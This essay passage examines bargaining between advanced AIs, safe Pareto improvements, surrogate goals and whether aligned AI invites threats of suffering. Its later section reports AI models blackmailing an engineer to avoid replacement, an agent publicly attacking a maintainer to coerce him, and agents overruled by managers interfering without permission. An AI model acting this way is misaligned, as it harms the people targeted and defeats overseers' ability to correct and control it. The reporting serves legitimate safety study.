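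Martín Soto argues that updateless agents face an unavoidable trade-off. Bob has to decide in advance how much his later behaviour should depend on what he learns about Alice. If it depends a lot, he can avoid a fight when she turns out to be committed, but she can exploit this by committing herself. Ignoring what he learns would prevent this exploitation, but he then couldn't avoid the fight. The better choice depends on his initial beliefs about agents like her. No rule works for every set of beliefs, so two updateless agents with different initial beliefs may choose policies that clash.

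Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent can keep learning, but says the problem remains because the agent still uses its initial beliefs to decide how to respond to what it learns.

Another commenter suggested a compromise: agents would be updateless about what they observe but would update normally on the results of their own reasoning. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that anyone can separate the two kinds of information cleanly. He also doubts that every agent would give up the advantage of ignoring the results of its reasoning, since Bob, if he updates on his results, will adapt to an Alice who ignores hers.

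Soto also doesn't think superintelligent agents would necessarily avoid this problem. As an agent becomes more capable, it gets easier for it to beat a human at the board game Go, but not to beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. He thinks bargaining is more like playing a copy. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick each other out of a slightly larger share.

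### Putting a delay before commitments bind

Filip Sondej proposed a protocol that gives agents a chance to withdraw clashing commitments. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, which records when each one arrived. Every commitment then stays tentative for a fixed period.

Suppose the period is one minute, and Alice and Bob both demand 60% of a resource. Alice publishes her demand one second before Bob. During the minute, each submits a final decision in scrambled form, so that nobody can read it yet but everybody can later confirm that it hasn't changed. A decision may depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's commitment takes effect earlier. Bob can therefore submit "I withdraw if Alice keeps her demand", but Alice can't submit the equivalent. When the minute ends, they reveal their decisions.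 If Alice kept her demand, she gets 60% and Bob accepts 40%.

The secrecy is necessary because agents that could reveal their final decisions early would start a new race to do so. Under Sondej's rules, anyone who learns a decision too soon can cancel the commitment, so Alice would risk cancellation by showing Bob her decision.

He also adds a rule that lets the two sides improve on a hasty result. In his version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 points in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. The late driver can offer to stop, publicly admit that his opponent is braver and give her one point if she stops too. The added rule lets her make stopping conditional on his later promise, so she gets 11 points instead of 10 and he loses 1 instead of 20.

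The protocol works only if agents can't make equally credible commitments elsewhere, which Sondej considers the hardest part. An agent could also break the rules by announcing its decision and paying a reliable intermediary to submit it. Bob might also refuse to back down despite being late, to look ruthless in future dealings.

In cases of extortion, the protocol would do more to prevent suffering than to prevent theft. If Alice registers her threat before Bob registers his refusal, the rules push him to give in, so she gets her $1,000 and doesn't press the button. Bob would do better to register his refusal before anyone thought of threatening him, but that moves the race to when the system opens. Sondej accepts this and aims for a single race at the beginning, with no advantage for speed after that.

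### Safe Pareto improvements

Instead of trying to prevent clashes, agents could agree to make them less destructive. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer gave a formal account of safe Pareto improvements, or SPIs, the wider class of changes to which surrogate goals belong. An SPI leaves nobody worse off, whatever strategies the agents started with. In symbols, let p be the agents' original strategies, f(p) the changed ones, and uᵢ the payoff to agent i. The change f is an SPI if

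uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)

for every agent i and for every p in some set of possible strategies. The word "safe" refers to that last condition, because nobody has to predict which strategies the agents would have used.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Demand Game shows how this can work. Two sides want the same thing and let representatives decide how hard to press for it. In the version below, with invented sums, Alice and Bob both claim $4,000 and each sends an AI agent. An agent can go armed or unarmed, and can demand the money or yield. The table gives gains and losses in thousands of dollars, Alice's first.

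| | Bob armed, demands | Bob armed, yields | Bob unarmed, demands | Bob unarmed, yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice armed, demands | −5, −5 | 4, 0 | 10, −6 | 10, −6 |
| Alice armed, yields | 0, 4 | 2, 2 | 10, −6 | 10, −6 |
| Alice unarmed, demands | −6, 10 | −6, 10 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Alice unarmed, yields | −6, 10 | −6, 10 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If two armed agents both demand the disputed money, they fight and each loses $5,000. If two unarmed agents both demand it, they go to court, where lawyers take half and each agent gets $1,000. If only one agent is armed, it takes the disputed money and another $6,000 from the other. Going unarmed is therefore always a mistake for an agent deciding on its own, so both arm themselves, and nobody can predict whether they will fight.

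Alice and Bob can improve on this by agreeing to send their agents unarmed and telling them to treat a clash of demands as if it cost each side $5,000. The agents face the same choice between demanding and yielding as before, with the same apparent payoffs, so they should make the same decisions. But if both demand the money, each side actually gains $1,000 instead of losing $5,000, and no other result changes. If each agent would have demanded the money half the time, independently of the other, the average result for each side rises from $250 to $1,750.

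The argument assumes that agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves. An agent that knew the $5,000 loss was pretend might be bolder. DiGiovanni describes the Demand Game as something like a surrogate goal on both sides, because each agent treats a mild loss as if it were a terrible one.

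Both sides also have to keep the agreement, since Alice would lose $6,000 if she disarmed and Bob didn't. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) is about promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players did. For example, players can promise not to use certain moves. They can also promise to let the moves they announce in a "token game" determine what they really do. Alice and Bob could promise to go to court if both announced "demand" instead of "yield". Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that deciding whether an SPI exists is easy for some classes of games. For others it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

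In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. He mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent. A simulated war would be a poor substitute if the simulation were detailed enough for the people in it to suffer.

SPIs have two attractive features for an aligned AI. The two sides don't have to agree on what is fair, and disagreement about fairness is what led to war between the AIs with different bargaining solutions. In the examples above, each side also keeps making its original demands, so the SPI makes neither easier to exploit. But a threatener that can create suffering with few resources has little to gain from an SPI, because it saves only those resources by not carrying out its threat, so even a slight suspicion about the agreement could keep it from joining.

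### Falling back after a failed negotiation

DiGiovanni and his co-authors developed another kind of SPI in 2024. They study agents that negotiate through programs that can read each other. A renegotiation program follows its original strategy by default. If both sides have submitted renegotiation programs and the two fail to agree, each program proposes a less destructive outcome, and they adopt it if their proposals match.

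Suppose two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands that half of the successor's values be its own. The other demands 80%, and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get that share. These demands are incompatible, so without renegotiation the second AI sets off the device. If both AIs use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then fall back on trying to take over without doomsday devices. Both prefer this conflict to the device going off.

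The 2024 paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. Under its scheme, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. For example, when two AIs both demand 60%, each gets at least 40%. An agent also doesn't offer the other side more than the other side would have got by conceding, because that would reward the other side for holding out.

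This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **Independent commitments:** The agents choose their programs without influencing each other's choice. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the main argument may not need this, but the details still need checking.
- **Beliefs about those who opt out:** An agent that joins must not expect others to bargain harder against it because it has joined. One reason to accept this is that the agent can withhold the fallback from anyone who does bargain harder.
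- **Checkable alternatives:** Each agent can verify not only what the other's program will do, but also what it would have done in response to different programs.

The second assumption looks fragile. An agent may respond to crude information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, because it fears that more detailed information would let others exploit it. It could then press harder against everyone who uses SPIs. DiGiovanni also reports that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The third assumption may be impossible to meet for neural networks that nobody can fully inspect.

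### Why an agent might choose something else

Oesterheld has raised a different problem, which he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. An SPI improves on the default, but it needn't improve on every other option. In the Demand Game, the default is for Alice to tell her agent the true payoffs, and the SPI beats that. But she could instead tell her agent that fighting costs nothing, so that it always demands the money. If Bob's agent saw this and yielded, she would get $4,000, more than the SPI gives her on average.

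DiGiovanni and his co-authors try to close the gap by looking for changes that improve any strategy the agents might start with, including Alice's reckless one. Renegotiation is one such change, because the fallback can follow any failed negotiation. The agents still need a reason to agree on the same fallback, which the conditions in the 2024 paper are meant to provide.

A more practical worry is that people take more risks when accidents do less harm. In the earlier example, two AIs may each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. When a clash destroys everything, each locks in 20% of the time and gets an average of 48%. If an SPI instead leaves each of them with 20% after a clash, locking in is worthwhile as long as the chance that the other has done so is below one in three, so each locks in a third of the time. Clashes rise from 4% of encounters to 11%, and the average share falls to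 about 47%. If a clash left each AI with 40%, as much as it would have got by conceding, both would always lock in and each would get only 40%, less than the 48% they averaged when clashes destroyed everything.

This doesn't contradict the definition of an SPI, which compares results for a given set of original strategies. The trouble comes from agents that choose more aggressive strategies because they expect the SPI to protect them. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might prevent this:

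- **Participation independence:** An agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** An agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

An AI could satisfy participation independence and still cause the problem. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not the other AI takes part, but only because it expected the other to take part. If it had known that the other would stay out, it would have demanded 50%. Foreknowledge independence rules this out. Researchers don't yet agree on whether it is necessary, but the toy calculation suggests that something like it is needed.

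The timing of surrogate goals matters for the same reason. If an AI already has its surrogate goal when it decides how hard to bargain, threats against that goal would hurt it, so it has no reason to be reckless. If it makes its demands before it acquires the goal, it can do so knowing that a different agent will face the consequences.

### CLR's agenda and the first tests

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. He expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but he sees reason to work on them now because an early AI, or the people in charge of it, might make a hasty commitment that rules SPIs out, or might take away other agents' reasons to accept them.

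A sensible safety rule could stop an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. This would happen if developers forbade the AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve a change. DiGiovanni suggests letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it has no way to consult a human. But an AI could try to use this exception to change its values for other reasons, so developers would have to define it carefully.

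The agenda includes plans to test whether current language models would make such mistakes. A model fails if, without considering safer alternatives, it endorses an irreversible commitment that could rule out SPIs, even when a user asks for the commitment. It also fails if it doesn't suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable, or if it rushes a high-stakes decision when it has the time and tools to find out more. Other tests check whether a model understands what an SPI is and whether it is overconfident about questions on which experts disagree. The testing would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents and more realistic simulations.

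They focus on clear mistakes because training a model to bargain differently in general could backfire. For example, a model trained to be cautious about every commitment might delay the ones that make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) possible.

Early results are modest. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no failure rates. In the agenda, DiGiovanni reports only informally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. He thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much we can learn about later models from today's.

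CLR is also building a benchmark to measure how well models understand and reason about SPIs, partly so that researchers know which open questions they can hand over to AI. It says very limited capacity is holding the work back, and it planned a four-week online course for August 2026 to bring in more people.

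## Judging whether building an aligned AI invites threats

Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are meant to protect an AI that cares about suffering. A cruder protection would be to build an AI that doesn't care. If Bob were indifferent to losing his money, Alice's button would be worth nothing to her and she would keep her $500. Applied to suffering, this becomes a short argument:

1. Threatening to create suffering can win a concession only from someone who minds the suffering and has something to give up.
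2. An aligned AI minds suffering and controls resources.
3. Building one therefore gives indifferent actors a motive to threaten suffering, which they would lack if every powerful agent were as indifferent as they are.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines people creating an AI with their own values, only for it to get into fights with other value systems "across the multiverse". He writes, "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead." A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it would probably kill everyone in the process. Kokotajlo doesn't recommend building one or claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify far more work on preventing them. He adds that he wouldn't be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter even more than aligning AI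 with human values.

*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an essay for people who care most about preventing very bad futures, accepts the core of the argument that building an aligned AI invites threats. An aligned AI would never itself create a dystopia through extortion, but only an AI with aligned values would provoke the threat. That could happen while several AIs compete for control of the future, or much later, if an aligned AI spreading through space meets an alien AI.

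### Who else could be threatened

People mind suffering too, so there is already a motive to threaten it. An unaligned AI could threaten to torture hostages unless a data centre manager gave it access, even if no one had built an aligned AI. Alignment changes how long the motive lasts and how much a threatener could gain. If indifferent AIs take over, people will soon control nothing worth extorting, but if an aligned AI survives, someone who minds suffering may hold a large share of the world's resources for a very long time.

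Building an obedient AI with no values of its own wouldn't avoid such threats. Suppose Bob's AI cares only about following his orders. Alice can threaten Bob, who then orders the AI to pay. She gains leverage whenever someone who cares about suffering also has power, and it makes little difference whether that is Bob or his AI. One advantage of keeping Bob in charge is that he can revise his policy as he learns more about threats, whereas an AI that overrides him might be stuck with a bad one. But Bob may also be easier to frighten than the AI.

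Threats could also come from an AI that is aligned with its owner. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, treats threats as a problem between groups with different moral views. In its example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she then uses for things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. An AI that served Alice faithfully would make her threats for her. Getting AIs to do what their owners want would therefore not remove this danger, as long as some owners are indifferent to suffering and willing to extort.

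Unaligned AIs also have goals that others can threaten. A paperclip maximizer might give up a lot of steel to stop a rival from melting its paperclips. A world of such AIs could contain as many threats as any other, but carrying out those threats would mostly destroy paperclips.

The indifferent world may be less safe than that suggests. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) is part of a series on conflict between AIs. The series points out that a conflict that is bad by human standards may not be bad by the AIs' own. Two AIs that ignore suffering would have no reason to spare bystanders. Training could also produce spite. If developers keep whichever AI beats its competitors, they may select for AIs that want others to do badly, and such an AI might hurt surviving people without expecting any concession in return.

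So the argument is right that alignment adds a motive for threatening suffering, but there would be such a motive even without alignment. How much alignment adds to the risk of such threats depends on whether anyone could act on that motive.

### What a rival would need

To threaten an aligned AI, a rival first has to survive alongside it. If one aligned AI gained control of the world before any competitor became powerful, nobody nearby could threaten it. Present-day development doesn't look much like that. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models from six different developers. One developer might still pull far ahead. But a project that spends time on safety may also lose its lead to one that doesn't, and the aligned AI would then have to catch up.

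The rival also has to be able to create suffering and prove it. Proof is difficult if the threat involves digital minds, because the target may doubt that they feel anything. Threatening living people avoids this problem, but harming everyone alive would still fall short of an s-risk in Baumann's sense, which requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. The largest threats therefore depend on digital minds. A rival could try to make their suffering easier to prove by copying human minds into computers, but the target might still doubt that the copies were conscious.

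An aligned AI that doubts whether digital minds can suffer is still not safe from threats. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* argues that because the stakes are so high, even a credence of 5% or less that digital minds can suffer has a large effect on the expected harm.

Finally, the rival has to expect more from a threat than from its other options, including trade. The difference in values that makes extortion attractive also makes trade attractive. Suppose a paperclip maximizer plans to run its factories with software that suffers, but could switch to slightly slower software that doesn't. The maximizer would lose little by switching, and an aligned AI would value the switch greatly, so the aligned AI can offer some steel in return. Forethought's essay describes the same kind of bargain between people. If most people care little about the welfare of digital beings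 but could improve it with little sacrifice, a minority that does care could pay them to do so.

In a world of indifferent AIs, nobody would make that offer. An aligned AI thus gives a rival a reason to reduce suffering as well as a reason to threaten to cause it. Which reason is stronger depends largely on the aligned AI's reputation. If it is known to pay rivals to change what they would have done anyway, but not to withdraw harms they invented to extract payment, a rival should gain more from trading than from making threats.

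### Whether the threat would work

The most common reply to the worry that an aligned AI would invite threats is that a capable AI would refuse to give in, and rivals would know it. That should deter a threatener that is still weighing whether to go ahead, but not one that has already committed itself, has misjudged the target or wants the harm for its own sake.

An aligned AI could also deter rivals by promising to destroy their factories if they carried out a threat. If the AI grew much faster than its rivals, it might eventually be able to stop them from threatening anyone.

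Kokotajlo notes that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people. For example, a rival could hide copies of itself in many places and still have enough hardware after retaliation to carry out its threat. A lead in total resources may therefore protect the aligned AI less than it would in an ordinary war, because the rival only has to keep some computers running rather than win battles.

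In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the further asymmetry that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. An aligned AI might well have the same scruples. It could threaten a rival's property, but it would have to hold back if the rival cared most about something the AI also valued.

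Another reply is that the aligned AI may not be willing to give up as many resources to prevent suffering as the threatener needs. Handing resources to an indifferent rival could also cause suffering. Suppose that giving up a tenth of its resources would cause 1,000 units of suffering, because the AI could no longer prevent suffering elsewhere and the rival would use the resources carelessly. The rival threatens to cause 2,000 units and has a 30% chance of following through. Refusing then leads to 600 units on average and giving in leads to 1,000, so the AI should refuse even if it cares only about preventing suffering.

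The rival can respond by asking for less. If it demanded a hundredth of the AI's resources instead of a tenth, and the suffering fell in proportion, complying would lead to only 100 units of suffering. Considered on its own, that demand is worth meeting. The exchange rate therefore limits what a threatener can ask for, but doesn't make extortion impossible.

### Threats that AI systems have made

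Nobody has observed one AI threatening another with suffering, but there is some evidence that AI systems will make threats when doing so serves their goals.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes 2025 experiments that tested 16 major models from several developers in simulated workplaces. Some models resorted to blackmail when it was necessary to pursue their goals. In the best-known scenario, a model facing replacement could threaten to reveal an engineer's affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. According to Anthropic, the models acknowledged the ethical constraints and went ahead anyway.

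These were threats in the full sense. The model announced a harm that depended on the engineer's choice, and it could have revealed the affair with almost no loss to itself. It only had to infer that the engineer cared about his marriage, without caring about the marriage itself. But the rates don't estimate how often a future AI would extort a rival. The experimenters had designed situations in which blackmail served the model's goals and the target was a person with an embarrassing secret. A powerful AI deciding whether to threaten another AI would have more alternatives and face greater risks.

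Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, dispute the usual interpretation of such results as signs of alignment failure or malign agency, and emphasise patterns of human interaction that models have learned. That may be the better explanation, but a threat copied from human behaviour can still extract a concession from its target, and whether the system would carry it out doesn't depend on malice.

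Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning that it never blackmails in it. Anthropic now thinks the earlier models' blackmail came mostly from their initial training on large amounts of text, and that its later safety training did too little to discourage it. At the time, the vast majority of that safety training was ordinary chat that included no examples of a model using tools to act on its own.

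Showing models the right answer was not enough to remove the behaviour. When Anthropic trained a model on examples of resisting temptations similar to those in the tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding reasoning about values and ethics to the examples reduced the rate to 3%. Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

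This suggests that developers can train a model not to make threats, but gives less reason to think they can tell whether they have succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this type, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own.

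Outside of tests, at least one AI agent has tried to coerce someone. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that submitted code to a widely used programming library. When the volunteer who maintains the library rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Because the harm came first, the case is more like a threatener carrying out part of a threat to show resolve than like Alice's opening demand.

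Simulations by Lynch and colleagues also bear, less directly, on AI systems as targets of threats. In one, a fictional research project at an AI company is about to train a model in a way that would weaken its ability to examine itself. The AI agent running the experiment has objected that the model would no longer be able to say that it withdraws its consent, but its managers have overruled it. Ten of the twelve agents tested interfered without permission in at least a quarter of their 20 runs, and most of them told the team what they had done. The researchers think this suggests that many models consider the welfare concern important enough to act on.

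An AI that will defy its operators to protect another model might also make concessions to protect one. This inference is speculative, because the researchers found the scenario by searching for failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which interfered most, also said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Still, the scenario suggests that threateners may be able to exploit an AI's concerns before anyone builds a fully aligned AI.

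### Comparing three worlds

Powerful AIs could also cause suffering in ways that don't involve threats, and a fair comparison has to include these. According to *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an AI indifferent to suffering would create suffering minds for the slightest benefit to its goals. It might run huge numbers of sentient subroutines, such as robot overseers and robot scientists, or simulate the history of evolution for research. An aligned AI might do some of this too, but it would accept less detailed simulations or less efficient robots to avoid causing pain.

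An aligned AI would bring some risks of its own. It might simulate nature for its beauty, including animals that suffer, or fill virtual-reality games with characters who can feel. It might also use a definition of suffering that excludes minds people would have come to care about after more thought. Because people value conscious life, an AI with their values would probably create more of it than a paperclip maximizer would.

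People disagree about how much suffering an indifferent AI would cause. One argument is that suffering minds are a very particular arrangement of matter, so an AI with unrelated goals would probably create none. The essay argues instead that a future full of goal-directed activity is likely to contain a lot of both happiness and suffering, simply because there would be so much of it.

These numbers are invented to show how the considerations fit together. Let one unit be the suffering that unaligned AIs would cause as a by-product if they controlled everything. An aligned AI in sole control would cause 0.1 units by mistake. If aligned and unaligned AIs each held half the resources, the suffering they caused as a by-product would total 0.55 units.

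In that shared world, suppose the following chances:

- The rival has a 50% chance of being able to create the threatened suffering and prove it well enough.
- If it can, it has a 20% chance of making the threat.
- If it makes the threat, the aligned AI has a 90% chance of refusing.
- If the aligned AI refuses, the rival has a 30% chance of carrying out the threat.

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 2.7% chance that a threat is carried out. In each of the other two worlds, let the chance be 0.1%. It isn't zero because an aligned AI in sole control might still meet a distant rival, and someone who cares about suffering might still hold a few resources in a world run by unaligned AIs.

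| World | By-product suffering | Chance of an executed threat | Total if the threat causes 10 units | Total if the threat causes 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aligned AI in control | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Aligned and unaligned AIs together | 0.55 | 2.7% | 0.82 | 3.25 |
| Unaligned AIs only | 1 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.10 |

The world with one aligned AI in control is the best in both columns. The shared world is better than the unaligned one if an executed threat causes 10 units of suffering, but much worse if it causes 100. The two worlds are equally good if it causes about 17.

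The size of the threat affects the result most. Raising all four probabilities in the list to 100% would increase the risk only 37-fold, whereas estimates of the threat's size could easily differ by a factor of thousands. A rival carrying out a threat could use its hardware to run only minds in constant agony, while minds that exist to do a job might suffer only occasionally. But a very large threat may take more hardware than the rival is willing to give up.

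The size of a threat matters relative to the suffering that indifferent AIs would cause by accident. Someone who thinks they would cause only a hundredth as much should count a 10-unit threat as a 1,000-unit one. Much of the disagreement about whether alignment is dangerous because it invites threats may therefore be about what indifferent AIs would do without any threats.

The people building an AI have little control over how much suffering a rival could create, but they may be able to change how likely the rival is to threaten it. If clear evidence that the AI refuses threats cut that chance from 20% to 2%, the total for the shared world with a 100-unit threat would fall from 3.25 to 0.82, which is better than the unaligned world. Trade would also help. If the aligned AI could trade with the rival to halve the rival's by-product suffering, the threat size at which the shared world becomes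 worse than the unaligned one would rise from about 17 units to about 27.

The chances in the list also depend on one another. Suppose the aligned AI gave in nine times out of ten, and the rival, knowing this, demanded everything whenever it could. The chance of an executed threat would fall from 2.7% to 1.5%, but the rival would take the aligned AI's resources 45% of the time and cause more suffering with them. With a 10-unit threat, the total would be about 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.82 from mostly refusing. With a 100-unit threat, it would be about 2.25, better than the 3.25 from mostly refusing. Mostly giving in could turn out worse than these totals if other threateners heard of it.

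Builders can't simply choose one of these worlds. Suppose unaligned AIs will take over unless someone builds an aligned AI, and building one leads either to its sole control or to the shared world. If threats cause 10 units of suffering, building it reduces suffering either way. If they cause 100, building it reduces expected suffering only if the chance of sole control is above about 70%, and if they cause 1,000, only if that chance is above about 97%.

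This doesn't make a case for seizing control, even within the example. An AI whose builders wrongly believe it is aligned would be dangerous in sole control, and the table has no row for an almost aligned AI. The table also counts only suffering. Most people would also care a lot about whether humanity survives and about the good an aligned AI could do. Counting these makes the world of unaligned AIs look far worse.

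### What researchers conclude

MacAskill and Moorhouse count good outcomes as well as bad ones, and still consider threats a major problem. In their essay for Forethought, they ask how close the future could come to the best achievable one if groups with different values bargained with one another. They find that even a small risk of threats being carried out can remove much of the future's expected value. As an invented example, if the same resources could create a hundred times as much bad as good, using 1% of them to carry out threats would cancel the good from the other 99%.

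If carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful fraction of resources, they think a future close to the best is likely on only one kind of moral view. On that view, the total value the world can contain is limited, good and bad things offset each other before the limit applies, and the bad doesn't weigh much more heavily than the good. If good and bad instead have separate limits of equal size, a large enough civilisation would probably reach both, and the future would be worth nothing overall.

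MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if doing so requires some sacrifice. They aren't confident that law could do this, because the different groups might not all accept a legal system that reliably stopped threats, and such a system might not last. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of their essay, warns that if nobody prevents threats, the future could end up worse than nothing. But they say they haven't looked into the issue in much depth. They also say that little public writing on it exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to make them.

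*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* considers extortion as one of several ways in which partial success at alignment could turn out worse than failure. In another, an AI told to create as many happy minds as possible might, because of a design flaw, create enormous numbers of minds in conditions that make some of them suffer. The essay judges alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for reducing suffering if researchers pay little attention to such outcomes, and strongly positive if they work hard to avoid them. It recommends building AIs that people can still correct, and perhaps starting with a limited AI that stabilises the world without containing a full description of human values. That would give people more time to work out how to handle threats, although they would remain possible targets.

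The Center on Long-Term Risk treats alignment and conflict as partly separate problems. It argues that an AI sincerely trying to do what its overseers want may still end up in a conflict they wouldn't endorse. It might be bad at cooperating, misunderstand what its overseers want from a negotiation, or make a catastrophic decision despite consulting them. The Center also argues that alignment may not be necessary to reduce conflict. Developers who fail to give an AI the right goals might still make it less inclined to fight, even without knowing what goals it will end up with, for instance by not rewarding it during training for its rivals' losses. In the shared world, this could matter more than anything done to the aligned AI, because the most likely source of threats there is the AI whose alignment failed.
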